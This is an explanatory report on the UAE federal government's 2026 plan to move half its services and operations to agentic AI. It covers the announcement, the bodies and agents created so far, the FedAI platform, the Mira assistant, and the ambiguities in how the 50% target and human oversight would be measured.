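# Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum's plan to run half of the UAE federal government on agentic AI

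## What did Mohammed bin Rashid announce, and what reasons did he give?

Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is the Vice-President and Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the Ruler of Dubai, one of its seven emirates. On 23 April 2026, at a federal Cabinet meeting, he announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software along the way, with little or no human direction at each step. An AI agent is a single such system, built for a job such as checking tax records.

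Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from the UAE government, its state news agency WAM, or newspapers that carry their statements. These sources show clearly what officials promised but provide little independent evidence.

### The federal government and the emirates

Mohammed bin Rashid holds office at two levels of government, but the target applies only to the federal level. He has been Vice-President and Prime Minister since early 2006, when he succeeded his late brother Maktoum, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Government*. As Prime Minister, he chairs the Cabinet, the federal executive. The Cabinet ranks below the Supreme Council, which is made up of the rulers of all seven emirates. The Executive Affairs Authority's *Government in the United Arab Emirates* describes the council as the highest constitutional authority. The President, Mohamed bin Zayed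 Al Nahyan, who is also the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, heads the council.

Articles 120 and 121 of the constitution list the federation's responsibilities, according to the UAE Government's *The federal government* (2026). Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States*, an older reference work, gives foreign policy, defence, security, immigration and communications as examples. Residence visas are therefore a federal matter. Article 122 leaves everything else to the emirates, each of which has an executive council. Dubai's council is responsible for order, public utilities and the emirate's economic and social progress, according to the UAE Government's *The local governments of the seven emirates*.

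The target covers "federal government operations, procedures and services", according to a WAM report that TradeArabia published as *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. Officials have often said "UAE Government" without adding "federal", which can suggest that half of all public administration in the country is about to change.

Two similar programmes are separate from the federal target. Abu Dhabi launched a digital strategy in January 2025 that aims to make its government the world's first to be fully AI-powered by 2027, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. In Dubai, Crown Prince Hamdan bin Mohammed started a two-year programme to bring agentic AI into private companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*.

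### One licence renewal, three systems

Suppose a company has to renew a federal licence. It can do so only if it has paid its fines, has filed its tax return and holds valid insurance.

With a chatbot, the owner can ask which documents to send, what the fee is, or where to find the form. The owner still files the application, and an official still reads it. A wrong answer wastes the owner's time but doesn't change the government's records.

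A recommendation tool helps the official who handles a licence renewal. It compares the application with the records and suggests a decision, such as "approve", with reasons. The official may study the file or may accept the suggestion without studying it, but the licence isn't renewed until a person acts.

An agent starts with the goal of renewing every licence whose holder meets the conditions. It finds that this licence expires next month, looks up the fines, checks the tax record, and sees that the insurance certificate is out of date. It writes to the owner for a new one, reads the reply, determines that the company now qualifies, collects the fee, enters a new expiry date in the register and sends out the licence. No official has to handle the case unless the authority has set a rule that stops it for review. Older automation could also renew a licence unaided, but it followed steps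 that a programmer had fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. All three systems could use the same language model, but only the agent has permission to change the register.

Published descriptions match this fairly well. The National (2026) describes an agent that, once trained on a job, "can be left to perform it with minimal supervision". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* contrasts agents with conventional tools, which help with one task at a time.

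Official terms for the technology vary. When officials announced the Dubai programme for private companies, they described agentic AI as "self-executing and self-leading". The federal project's Arabic name, which appears in Emarat Al Youm's *القرقاوي* (2026), translates literally as "assisting AI". Arabic and English readers could therefore form different ideas of how much independence the government intends to give the AI.

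### The announcement of 23 April 2026

The official English account of the Cabinet meeting is Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In it, Mohammed bin Rashid set a goal of moving 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The deadline is April 2028 if counted from the day of the announcement. He did not specify exactly what the 50% is a share of.

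The phrase that drew the most attention was "without human intervention". Mohammed bin Rashid used it to describe the technology, saying that today's AI models can monitor changes, offer recommendations, manage operations and run a series of actions on their own. This claim about what models can do was not a promise to keep officials out of every case, but he did make autonomous decision-making part of the plan's aim.

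He also called AI the government's future "executive partner", but his wording changed within the day. In the official account, the partner would "support decisions", improve services, and evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. His English post on X, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026), went further. It said that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time". In the licence example, the recommendation tool supports a decision and the agent makes it.

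Mohammed bin Rashid attributed the project and its two-year timeline to a directive from the President. Mansour bin Zayed, another Vice-President, oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce carrying it out.

The announcement also said the government would assess ministers, directors general and whole entities over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards, their understanding of the new technology and their mastery of AI tools. The post on X listed only speed of adoption, quality of implementation, and mastery of AI in redesigning government work. Neither list includes lower costs or quicker services, which the project is meant to deliver, though a broad reading of "quality of implementation" could cover them. A minister rated on speed has some reason to hand decisions to agents early,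 before anyone has settled what happens when an agent gets one wrong.

Two years is a short time to redesign the government's policies, processes and procedures around AI, as the government described. In *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market analysts IDC, told Computer Weekly that the UAE largely has the computing capacity already, which few governments can claim. He thinks the hard part is redesigning workflow and policy, "a multi-year change management exercise". The licence example shows why, because an agent can check a tax record only if the tax authority keeps it in usable form and lets another authority's software read it. The Cabinet seems to have had this in mind, since at the same meeting it approved a policy making digital records the official source of core data and another requiring entities to collect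 data once and share it.

### The stated reasons, and the evidence offered for each

**Lower cost.** The government said the project would help reduce operating costs. It did not say by how much, give a current cost per transaction for comparison, or explain whether the savings would come from smaller staffs, fewer contractors or less time per case. It gave a partial explanation in November 2026, when the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared technical platform on which federal entities are to build and run agents. Entities will be able to share solutions and so lower their development costs, according to the WAM report published as Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This suggests that shared agents will cost less than agents that each ministry builds alone, but the government has offered no evidence on whether an agent renews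 a licence more cheaply than the present arrangement.

**Productivity.** The April announcement gave no number for this either. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November aims to at least halve the time that government operations and the drafting of strategies take, and to improve the quality and accuracy of what the government produces by 90%. Gulf News reported no results alongside these targets. The 90% target is hard to interpret without a baseline. It might mean that an office making ten errors in every hundred files would make only one, but it is not obvious what it would mean for a policy paper.

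**Faster and more proactive services.** A proactive service is one the government starts before anyone applies, as the agent did when it detected the expiring licence. In May 2026 Mohammed bin Rashid spoke of a government that "operates and serves people around the clock", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. This seems plausible, because software can run outside office hours and much of the delay comes from waiting for someone to open a file. In November he said people would spend less time on government transactions and have more time for their work. He gave no before-and-after waiting times that would test this claim.

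The nearest thing to evidence is the government's record with ordinary digital services. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the government reported more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services for 2025, with 92% satisfaction for the priority services. These figures show that agents would have a large digital base to work from, but they predate the project, and 92% satisfaction leaves limited room for agents to improve on that measure.

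**Being first.** Mohammed bin Rashid said the UAE would be the first government in the world to deploy agentic AI largely across its sectors and operations. This was partly a boast, but it also implied an argument about competition between countries. The National spelled it out, saying that the country gives itself a head start by introducing agentic AI throughout government rather than in one or two departments. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East offers some outside support. It writes that governments worldwide have been exploring the technology and that the UAE's efforts stand out for scale and speed. This supports the claim to be first in ambition, but being first in deployment depends on finishing the plan. Abu Dhabi, which is part of the same federation, is also seeking a similar title.

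How long a lead would last is uncertain. Ranjan expects other Gulf states to feel compelled to match the UAE, which would be a sign of its influence but would shrink its lead. A government that goes first also cannot learn from others' mistakes.

**"People come first."** He presented this as a principle that stays the same while technology changes, so one would not expect data to support it. He also committed to training every federal employee in AI, and the November strategy put their number at 80,000. Later in 2026, when he approved a new federal authority for AI and data, he spoke of a government "built around people, not paperwork", as quoted in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. The 23 April announcement contained no commitment about jobs. If the lower costs are meant to come from savings on staff, this reason is in tension with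 the first, and training alone does not resolve that.

### From advice to execution

The UAE had been preparing for a plan like this for years. In October 2017 it appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the first such post in the world. Two decisions from 2025 are more informative comparisons, because they brought AI into the centre of government but limited it to giving advice.

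In April 2025 the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into law-making. The planned database would link federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services, so that AI could track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent", a figure that covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. This was a forecast made on the day the Cabinet approved the system, but some later accounts present it as a result. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, wrote in September 2026 that the initiative had "successfully accelerated" legislation by up to 70%, without a measurement to support the claim.

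The second decision came on 20 June 2025, when Mohammed bin Rashid announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The National reported that the system would analyse decisions as these bodies made them and give technical advice.

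On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. Using an approved set of sources, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject put to ministers, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. The system also follows up on decisions around the clock. The government did not mention the January date in its announcement or explain how the Advisor relates to the "advisory member" of the year before. Middle East AI News treats the two as stages of one effort, which is probably right.

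The April 2026 target is for AI that does more than advise. In May the government described it as models capable of "executing tasks and making decisions independently". Ministers can notice and ignore an adviser's mistake, but if an agent wrongly refuses a company a licence, the refusal has already been made by the time the company learns of it.

The government uses the term "agentic AI" for both, though. It calls the Cabinet AI Advisor agentic AI, and at the September meeting the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "supported by" agentic AI, without specifying which steps the software would perform. The Advisor may well work through many steps unaided when it prepares an analysis, but ministers still receive a recommendation. If that counts as agentic, a ministry could move a service to agentic AI and have its staff make every decision.

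## How is the plan being carried out?

By early December 2026, just over seven months into the two-year plan, the government had set up a chain of command, launched four AI agents and approved a shared platform for building more. Its main public accounts give no performance figures for the four agents and don't name any ministry that uses one.

An official launch shows that the government has presented a system, but not necessarily that anyone is using it. For example, Mohammed bin Rashid launched Mira, an AI assistant that will give the public access to federal services, on 23 November 2026, but nobody outside government can use it until March 2027.

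### Who does what

Mansour bin Zayed oversees the project and Mohammad Al Gergawi runs it. Al Gergawi leads the taskforce formed in April. He also chairs the Agentic AI Project Executive Committee, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026), and the project's National Committee, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). These may be three bodies or three names for much the same one.

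The work under Al Gergawi is split into tracks for public services, internal operations, policy work, staff training, and AI and data. Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister in Al Gergawi's ministry, heads the public services track, and Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, heads internal operations. The people who run the Cabinet's business are therefore in charge, rather than a single technology ministry.

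Mansour bin Zayed, who oversees the project, also chairs the council that reviews it. Mohammed bin Rashid renamed this council from the Ministerial Development Council to the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It examines the policies, laws and strategies that federal entities submit, makes recommendations to the Cabinet, and supervises plans to extend AI across federal operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

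Under a framework the Cabinet approved on 18 May 2026, the minister or head of each ministry or authority leads a team of senior staff responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The teams must start converting at least half of federal services and operations to agentic AI. They also set targets and choose the indicators for assessing the change.

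The newest body is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which Mohammed bin Rashid approved in June 2026 with Omar Al Olama as chairman. It took over the work of Al Olama's AI office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. It manages government data, sets standards for data and AI, and checks that federal entities comply, Dubai Media Office reported.

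The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, and the government hasn't explained how the authority and the taskforce divide their work. Both have a role in public services, for example, because the authority's mandate includes overseeing how those services are designed and delivered. Most likely, the taskforce pushes government entities to adopt agents, while the authority manages the data and rules that the agents depend on.

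### May: a list of services and four agents

At the 18 May meeting, the Cabinet also approved the first list of services to convert. The official account gives four categories (services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but doesn't name the services, so outsiders can't check later which of them have changed.

Two days later, the government launched its first four agents at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers, officials and media representatives. The descriptions in the table are based on Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

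| Agent | What it does | Who uses it | Acts alone or helps staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Streamlines the process of finding suppliers | Procurement teams | Helps staff |
| Tax auditing | Improves the checking of data and the review of tax cases | Not stated, presumably tax auditors | Not stated |
| Customer service (officially "Customer Happiness") | Finds information quickly for staff who deal with the public | Customer service staff | Helps staff |
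| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps to fix system problems | Technical teams | Possibly both |

None of these descriptions includes an agent making decisions about members of the public. The customer service agent, as described, could be little more than a good search tool, since an employee asks it for information and then answers the customer. The technical support agent may be the most independent, because "manages" could include tasks such as restarting a failed system without waiting for an engineer.

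The tax agent's role is the least clear. It may compare a company's return with other records and flag the differences for an auditor, who decides what to do, or it may choose which companies to audit, which would affect them before any auditor has looked at the file. The government's phrase "data verification and tax review processes" fits the first possibility better but doesn't exclude the second.

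The National's report on the launch again described agents as needing only limited supervision, which is more autonomy than these four are described as having.

The government has launched the four agents, but there is no public evidence of how much anyone uses them. It published no results at the launch and didn't say how many employees would use the agents, how many cases they had handled in testing or how often they made mistakes. Its accounts of later project meetings don't include these figures either.

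The usage figures at the retreat came from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which is not a federal entity. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the federal industry minister, said that it ran more than 115 agents in functions such as finance and auditing, and that it had trained 20,000 employees to build their own, resulting in 3,000 active models. He also said that "utilisation" was 80% over the previous 90 days, but the official account doesn't define the term. The figures suggest that a large state-owned organisation can use many agents for internal tasks. They are weaker evidence about the services that the public depends on, because ADNOC doesn't issue visas or audit taxpayers.

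### June to September: ninety days in fifty entities

More than 300 participants from 50 federal entities then attended a workshop in Dubai on 10 June, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026), a WAM report. Each entity had to choose one service or operation and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days.

The sprint had three phases. An entity chose a service, designed how it should work with an agent, and then planned the implementation by defining technical requirements and first steps. An entity that followed these phases exactly would have a plan rather than a working agent after 90 days, although the same report said the chosen services would launch within that time.

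Participants also discussed how to choose operations for agentic AI. They looked at how often staff perform an operation, how many transactions it involves each year and whom it serves. They then considered whether it was ready, which depended on clear written procedures, up-to-date data and how much of it was already automated. Finally, they weighed the expected effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction.

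Renewing a licence would score well on most of these criteria, while deciding a disputed case with an incomplete file would score badly. Starting with easier tasks is sensible, but early successes would then be little evidence of how well agents can do harder work. The reported criteria also didn't include how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Much of the work under discussion was internal. The operations track identified ten areas, including human resources, procurement, finance, legislative affairs, internal audit and building maintenance. An agent that schedules air-conditioning repairs at a ministry could count towards the target even if the public never noticed it.

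On 1 July the ministerial council discussed the project's timetable, stages and tracks, along with proposed projects in areas such as business and cybersecurity, as Aletihad reported in *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026).

The track for policy work started in August with a workshop for more than 100 federal officials. The track covers seven areas, including strategy, foresight, policies and government performance, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), which carried a WAM report. The officials discussed how to classify tasks, presumably to decide which ones suit AI. Their guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables". This is more modest than the "autonomous execution and decision-making" described in April, though it may apply only to policy work, where officials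 have more reason to keep control than in routine transactions.

The 90 days, counted from the workshop of 10 June, ended on 8 September. The next day, the ministerial council reviewed the results of the project's first phase. That phase covered building skills, surveying services and operations, and setting priorities, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), another WAM report. Ministries and other entities had submitted projects to launch "in the coming phase".

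WAM reported no launches from the sprints. Some entities may have met the deadline without publicity, and the submitted projects may differ from those chosen in June. But the government publicises this project at every stage, so it would probably have mentioned 50 new agents going live that week. The council also discussed setting up a laboratory to try out agentic AI in public services and holding competitions for employees to develop their own solutions. As far as the report shows, neither had started by then.

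### November: FedAI

On 25 November the Cabinet approved the project's strategy and the launch of FedAI, the shared platform for agents.

The government hopes that FedAI, a shared platform, will let it do most of the work of setting up agents once. Without such a platform, a ministry that wants an agent has to find a supplier, agree a contract, arrange somewhere secure to run the software and connect it to its records, and fifty entities would repeat much of that work.

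An entity can use the National AI Gateway to look through approved suppliers, available solutions, examples of how others use them and the requirements for connecting them to its own systems, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). For example, if the tax authority had built an agent that checks whether a company has filed its return, the authority that renews licences could adopt it without paying for a second one. Entities also share computing facilities and methods that have worked, and the government expects joint purchasing to become more efficient. At the same meeting, the Cabinet added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies, Gulf News reported.

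The published descriptions of FedAI explain how one entity can use another's solution, but not when one entity's agent may read another's files. The data-sharing policy that the Cabinet approved in April would presumably govern that access, and the new authority manages data sharing between federal entities.

The platform will host open models inside the country's own secure environment. Anyone can download an open model's files, so the government can run a copy on machines it controls, and what officials type doesn't have to leave those machines. Al Bayan reported that this would give entities regulated access to replace unregulated use of online tools, which suggests that some staff have been using public chatbots for government work.

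Developers of closed models don't release the model files, so using one normally means sending data to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, unless the contract provides for local hosting. The government calls all of FedAI "sovereign" but doesn't explain how it will handle closed models. The strategy aims to keep at least 90% of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure, so some could run elsewhere.

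Two days after the Cabinet meeting, the government named the first 17 partners:

- **UAE technology groups and telecoms companies:** G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42, Etisalat (also known as e&), du and Moro Hub.
- **International cloud and software companies:** Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere.
- **Other AI and technology companies:** SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC.

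Officials described the partners' contribution collectively as AI, cloud computing, digital infrastructure and advanced models, without saying what each partner would do. Arabic.AI will supply Arabic-language and sovereign AI capabilities, according to its press release in Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). The company develops its own language models, which could be important for an agent that has to read Arabic legal texts or correspondence. These accounts don't include the values of the partners' contracts or the terms on which an entity could switch suppliers.

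It is also unclear whether any entity is running an agent on FedAI yet. Hamdan bin Mohammed, who attended the partners' announcement as Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in Arabic on X that the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. In the English statement quoted in *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the goal was to "integrate AI into everyday government operations", with no mention of testing. The Arabic version suggests that much of the government's AI was still on trial in late November.

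### Mira, from March 2027

Mira is the part of the plan that most people would notice. People now have to know which entity provides a federal service and what documents it requires. A resident could instead tell Mira, in their own language, that their residence permit is about to expire. Mira would identify the right service, find the information that government entities already hold, and prepare the documents.

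According to Aletihad's Arabic edition, the assistant would then help review the data, confirm the request and complete the transaction, as the service requires. Mira would be more than a chatbot because it would carry a request through several steps, but it is unclear who would decide on the request. An AI agent at the immigration authority could approve the permit within seconds, or Mira could send a complete application to an official who decides in the usual way. The user might see little difference apart from the waiting time.

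Bin Taliah said the rollout would begin in March 2027 with a priority group of services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, Saseendran reported. The government aims to add all its services by the end of 2027, about four months before the deadline for the 50% target. In November the Cabinet ordered every federal entity to connect its services to Mira within set timelines and directed that executive teams be formed to speed up the work. Al Bayan also covered a workshop on preparing entities, which Al Gergawi attended on 30 November. The work so far is preparation, and Mira isn't in public use.

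The government has been less clear about whether people will be able to avoid using Mira. Aletihad's Arabic edition reported the Cabinet's decision under a headline calling Mira the "unified and exclusive platform" for UAE government services, and Sky News Arabia used the same words. Taken literally, this means other ways of applying will close. The English report in Gulf News doesn't use the word "exclusive". It describes an order to connect services to Mira and doesn't mention shutting anything down.

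"Exclusive" might mean only that Mira will replace the ministries' separate websites and apps, while service centres and telephone lines stay open. Whether they stay open matters most to people who have no smartphone or whose case doesn't fit Mira's categories. These reports contain no assurance that such people will still be able to deal with an official.

### Training and jobs

The Cabinet launched a programme on 18 May to train 80,000 federal employees. It divides them into leadership, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and people who will train others. A digital platform that uses agentic AI will give each employee lessons suited to their job and current skills. The government also announced a partnership with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, as Zawya reported.

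In late November the government added nine companies: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. According to Ata, they will provide training programmes, laboratories and workshops in which employees apply agentic AI to their daily work. All except ai71 and Accenture are also FedAI partners. Staff will benefit from learning on the systems they will use. But a company that trains a ministry's employees on its own products is also well placed to sell to that ministry, and those employees may learn less about alternatives.

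Ata describes the partnerships as developing the skills of Emirati federal employees, whereas the Cabinet's programme covers everyone "from ministers and senior executives to new joiners". It isn't clear whether foreign staff will get the same training. The government hasn't reported how many of the 80,000 have finished a course, or whether staff must pass one before supervising an agent.

Officials have said little about jobs, but they have been reassuring and have spoken as if employees will stay and work alongside the agents. In April, Mohammed bin Rashid promised training and said employees would manage the transformation, Dubai Media Office reported. In June, Al Gergawi said AI's capabilities "support employees" and help them finish tasks faster.

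The government has announced no job cuts in connection with the plan, but it hasn't said what will happen to a clerk whose whole job is checking applications that an agent can check. If a task takes half as long, a ministry could handle twice as many cases with the same staff, which would shorten queues, or manage with fewer people, which would reduce the wage bill.

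## What would count as half of the government running on AI agents?

Officials have worded the 50% target in several ways since April 2026, and the same set of agents could meet one version but not another. The government has not published a definition of a converted service or the total that the 50% refers to.

### Half of what?

In April Mohammed bin Rashid applied the target to "sectors and services", and the official account from Dubai Media Office added "operations" a few paragraphs later. In May the Cabinet left out sectors and asked for "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", Dubai Media Office reported. Two days later Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the project, said agentic AI was to power half of "our government work", according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). In October Omar Al Olama,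 the AI minister, said AI agents would deliver 50% of federal services, Emarat Al Youm reported.

Sectors are the hardest of these to count. Health might count as converted as soon as one health authority uses one agent, or only once agents do most of the work in the sector. Officials who counted sectors and services together would also count some changes twice, because a health permit is both a service and part of the health sector.

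The 50% figure could mean different things depending on whether officials count "services and operations" together or separately. If they count them together, a ministry with 10 public services and 90 internal operations, such as paying invoices, could convert 50 operations and no services and still report 50%. Al Gergawi seemed to rule this out in May, when he set a 50% target for each, but officials have since gone back to a single figure for both. They also haven't said whether each entity must reach half or only the federal government as a whole. If only the total counts, ministries that convert more than half could make up for one that converts nothing.

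Al Olama's version leaves out internal operations, so an agent that pays a ministry's invoices wouldn't count toward it. Half of "government work" is probably closest to what most people imagine the plan to mean, but officials would have to know how 80,000 employees spend their time to measure it.

Descriptions of the target also differ in how much the work would depend on AI. Al Bayan's Arabic report on the August workshop about policy work gave the target twice. Near the top, half of operations, procedures and services were to move to models "supported by" agentic AI. Near the end, half of sectors, services and operations were to move to models "based on" agentic AI. A search tool on a clerk's screen could support a service, but few people would describe the service as based on it.

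The government probably has a list of its work from which it could calculate half. Aletihad reported in September that the project's first phase included a survey of services, operations and tasks, but gave no totals. The list for policy work came late, since officials were still discussing how to draw it up at the August workshop. The Cabinet's list of the first services to convert is also unpublished, apart from its categories.

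The closest thing to a public baseline is the government's count of 1,633 services, which handled more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025. Half the services would be about 817, and half the transactions would be about 154 million a year. The government hasn't said it will use either number.

### How 50% can also be 4% or 2%

The share of government run by agents can depend heavily on whether services or transactions are counted. For example, a hypothetical authority might have 10 services and handle 1,000,000 transactions a year. If agents took over five small services that together handle 40,000 transactions, they would run 50% of the services but handle only 4% of the transactions. If an official had to approve half of those, agents would complete only 2% of all transactions without approval.

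- The authority has moved 50% of its services to agents.
- Agents handle 4% of its transactions.
- Agents complete 2% of its transactions without a person.

All three figures are correct, and the authority could truthfully announce that it had reached the target even though nothing had changed for the people who made the other 960,000 transactions.

The authority could also miss the target by a wide margin while changing far more of what the public experiences. If it gave agents only its busiest service, with 600,000 transactions, it would have converted 10% of its services but 60% of its transactions.

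Real entities may not behave like the one in the first case. The criteria from the June workshop included the number of transactions, which favours busy services. But the government also assesses ministers on how fast they adopt AI, and small services are usually quicker to convert. Starting small is also sensible because an agent's early mistakes then affect fewer people. If only the number of services counted, a ministry would have no reason to move on to the large ones.

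### How much must the agent do alone?

The invented example separated transactions that need an official's approval from those that don't, but in practice more than two arrangements are possible. The table shows four of them for a licence renewal, from the least independent agent to the most.

| Arrangement | What happens to the renewal |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts | The agent checks the records and prepares the file. An official decides and updates the register. |
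| The agent acts after approval | The agent prepares the renewal and waits. Once an official approves it, the agent issues the licence. |
| The agent acts under later review | The agent issues the licence. Officials check some or all renewals afterwards and can correct them. |
| The agent acts alone | The agent issues the licence, and no official looks at the case unless someone complains. |

The April phrase "without human intervention" described the technology, but the aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making" fits only an agent that acts before any official has looked at the case. In August, officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables", which fits an agent that drafts or waits for approval. It could also cover an agent whose actions officials review afterward, if leading means setting the rules and checking the results.

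That principle came from a workshop on policy work, but Al Bayan described it as guiding the government's transformation in general, so it may well apply to licences and permits too.

Al Olama came closest to describing how the arrangement would work. According to Emarat Al Youm, he said in October that a federal "control tower" records what agents do and how they reach decisions, so that staff and other AI systems can keep auditing them. That sounds as if agents act first and are reviewed later, although the same records would be useful if an official had to approve each step.

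None of these officials has said how independent an agent must be for its service to count, so a ministry could reach 50% with agents that only write drafts. Services that use such agents would count under the wording "supported by", though "delivered by AI agents" ought to exclude them.

Mira, the planned assistant for the public, could make the target even easier to meet. The government wants all its services on Mira by the end of 2027. If a service counts as converted once Mira can fill in the application, the government could report that it had converted 100% of its services several months early, even if officials still handled every application as they do now.

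Agents may also have more autonomy in practice than on paper. Suppose one official has to approve all 20,000 transactions in the invented example over 250 working days. That is 80 a day, or six minutes each in an eight-hour day, which is enough for a simple file. With 200,000 transactions, the official would have 36 seconds for each. The authority would still describe its agents as acting after approval, but they would be close to acting alone.

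### When do the two years end?

The two years end in April 2028 if counted from the announcement, but the government's public accounts don't give a calendar date, and later statements have made the deadline less clear. Al Olama spoke in mid-October of "the next two years". On 27 November Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Deputy Prime Minister, was still writing "within two years", as Gokulan reported. Taken literally, these statements would move the deadline to October or November 2028.

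Both men were most likely repeating the April slogan, not announcing an extension. The project also has an internal timetable. In October the ministerial council that supervises it reviewed a plan to launch agents in stages, Al Bayan reported, without giving dates for the stages. April 2028 is the fairest reading of the promise, but the government hasn't explicitly committed to that date.

It is also unclear what has to happen by the deadline. A ministry could launch an agent in the final week, after testing it on a few dozen cases, and count the whole service toward the target.

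### The strategy's other targets

Gokulan lists three more numerical targets in the strategy that the Cabinet approved in November. They are to cut the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and host at least 90% of agentic models and systems in secure government infrastructure.

Officials would need figures from before the agents were introduced, and a rule for when timing starts and stops, to check the time target. Suppose a renewal takes ten working days, including 30 minutes of an employee's time. An agent that cuts the 30 minutes to 15 halves the staff time, but the applicant may still wait ten days. Officials could probably reconstruct the old waiting times, since digital systems usually record when an application arrives and when someone closes it. The time taken to write strategies is harder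 to compare, because a ministry writes few of them and one that takes six months may have an easier subject than one that took a year.

To check accuracy, someone would have to sample decisions from before and after the change and work out how many were right, ideally without knowing which ones an agent had made. They would also have to count the 90% as a cut in errors, since accuracy that is already at 95% can't rise by 90%. Any quality score would depend on the judgment of whoever did the scoring.

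The infrastructure target is the easiest to check, because it requires only a list of systems and where each one runs. But a government could run nine out of ten systems on its own machines while the tenth, which handles most cases, runs elsewhere. It would also have to say whether a private company's data centre inside the country counts as government infrastructure.

Al Gergawi gave larger figures in May, Aletihad reported. The policy track was to make complex decisions ten times as fast and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%. He also said that the 80,000 federal employees, once trained, would have the productive capacity of 800,000. Halving the time a job takes lets the same staff do twice as much work, not ten times as much. The government may not have lowered its ambitions, because November's targets cover more kinds of work and the time target is a minimum. It hasn't explained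 how the two sets of figures are related.

Government entities will do much of the measuring themselves, since the teams that ministers lead choose their own indicators, according to Dubai Media Office. The government will assess ministers on the project, which gives them a reason to choose indicators that agents will do well on. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority could act as a check, since it monitors whether entities follow its standards. But the government hasn't said that the authority will audit the 50% figure, and it hasn't named an outside auditor.

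### What one ministry's results leave out

The UAE Ministry of Finance has already published detailed results for its call centre, which uses generative AI. *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) gives these figures for the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries resolved at first contact | 97.11% | 90% |
| Service quality score | 92.41% | 80% |
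| Customer happiness | 95.43% | 90% |
| Calls answered within 30 seconds | 93.40% | 90% |
| Average time to answer | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average handling time | 4 min 35 s | 5 min |
| Calls abandoned | 1.88% | 5% |

This is more than the government has published about any of the four agents it launched in May. The measures are specific and each has a target. A call centre that met every target would answer quickly and keep most callers satisfied.

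They don't show how much of this is due to AI. The ministry credits its new tools, which turn calls into text, gauge callers' mood, advise staff and answer written questions around the clock. It says that waiting times fell and satisfaction rose, but doesn't give the earlier figures, so the centre may have taken either 25 seconds or nine to answer before the tools arrived. The centre beat all seven targets, which could mean that the tools work very well or that the targets were easy.

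The ministry also left out the number of calls and the share of enquiries that AI handled without an employee. That share affects how to interpret the other figures, because if a chatbot takes the simple questions, employees are left with the difficult ones, and average handling time could rise even though the chatbot saves time overall. The figures don't show how often callers got a correct answer either. A call that left someone satisfied with wrong advice about a tax deadline might well count as a success on several of these measures.

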